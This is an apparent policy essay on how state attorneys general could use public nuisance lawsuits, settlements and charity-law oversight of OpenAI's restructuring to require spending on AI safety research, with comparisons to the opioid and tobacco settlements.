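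The opioid settlements show how states can direct money from lawsuits to a particular purpose. Thousands of governments sued drug companies over the addiction epidemic, often claiming that the companies had created a public nuisance. Three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion, at least 85% of which must go towards dealing with the epidemic. Approved uses include treatment, prevention and research. States could spend money from the 1998 tobacco settlement on almost anything, and most of it went to purposes other than reducing smoking.

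Oklahoma went further in its 2019 settlement with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue and the family that owned it agreed to provide about $177 million for a centre for addiction research and treatment at Oklahoma State University. A settlement with OpenAI might similarly pay for an independent centre to study how to contain and monitor AI agents. It might also commit OpenAI to devote 20% of its research compute to safety.

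A judge who ruled against OpenAI would be more likely to order better containment and monitoring than a minimum percentage for safety research, because those measures would directly address what went wrong in July. But a company can agree to broader terms in a settlement, and after accepting them it would find it hard to complain that California was regulating its research in Texas.

Public nuisance claims are less certain to succeed when a case goes to judgment. Oklahoma also won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial, but in 2021 the state's highest court threw out the award, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. California's courts have been more receptive, as the lead paint case showed. Bonta's claim also differs from Oklahoma's because it concerns OpenAI's own experiments rather than what customers did with a product.

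OpenAI may argue that the courts should stay out of the matter. In another case, it told a court that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American article by the plaintiff. That defence is weak against a state enforcing its own laws, because the federal political question doctrine mainly keeps federal judges from deciding matters that belong to Congress or the president. Because Bonta's case relies on general laws, it would probably also survive the FRONTIER Act.

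Other states' lawsuits could add pressure. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, Boone reports. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by not dissolving its safety research teams. Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders to stop misleading customers and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. It doesn't ask for a research minimum.

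A lawsuit's greatest weakness is that it binds only the defendant. If OpenAI alone had to use 20% of its research compute for safety, its rivals would share the benefit and could overtake it. On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) would avoid that problem if it succeeded. But private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, and they can't collect civil penalties. A state could bring the same claims against all five companies without proving a loss of its own.

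### What charity law obtained from OpenAI

Attorneys general also supervise charities and can object when one tries to give up assets that belong to its mission. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, both reviewed its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. They let the plan proceed in October 2025 after OpenAI made several concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, records the concessions Bonta obtained.

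Most of the terms concern who controls the company:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review how OpenAI develops its technology and stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, could no longer sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
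- The foundation gets access to the company's models, tools and employees.
- OpenAI must tell Jennings in advance about significant changes in how it is governed.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The most important, in its view, is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. This would protect directors who gave safety research 20% of the company's compute, even if investors lost money, but it doesn't require them to give it any particular share.

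None of the terms that the attorneys general or these critics have highlighted specifies how much money, staff or compute must go to safety research. The foundation's access to employees and tools comes closest, but it does not set a budget. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the foundation's control "is illusory" because the foundation had never imposed its values on the business. The attack on Hugging Face came nine months after the deal, which suggests that the new structure did not by itself produce adequate safeguards.

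The attorneys general might have found it easier to direct the OpenAI foundation's own money. Its stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Making it spend 1% of that on safety research each year would have secured $1.3 billion annually, close to the $1.56 billion that a 20% floor would redirect at Anthropic. This would also have fitted the attorneys general's role, since charity law is about using a charity's assets for its purpose. OpenAI announced at the time that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but didn't say how it would divide the money.

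Bonta and Jennings had this leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction that they could have challenged in court. They may not get another opportunity like it soon. But Bonta could ask for a safety share in a settlement of his lawsuit, which names the foundation as a defendant.

Charity law would not work against the other leading developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation but was never a charity, and Google and Meta are ordinary businesses. Delaware could try to reach more companies through its corporate law, but that law mainly governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. A duty to do research to protect the public goes well beyond that. Companies can also reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas.
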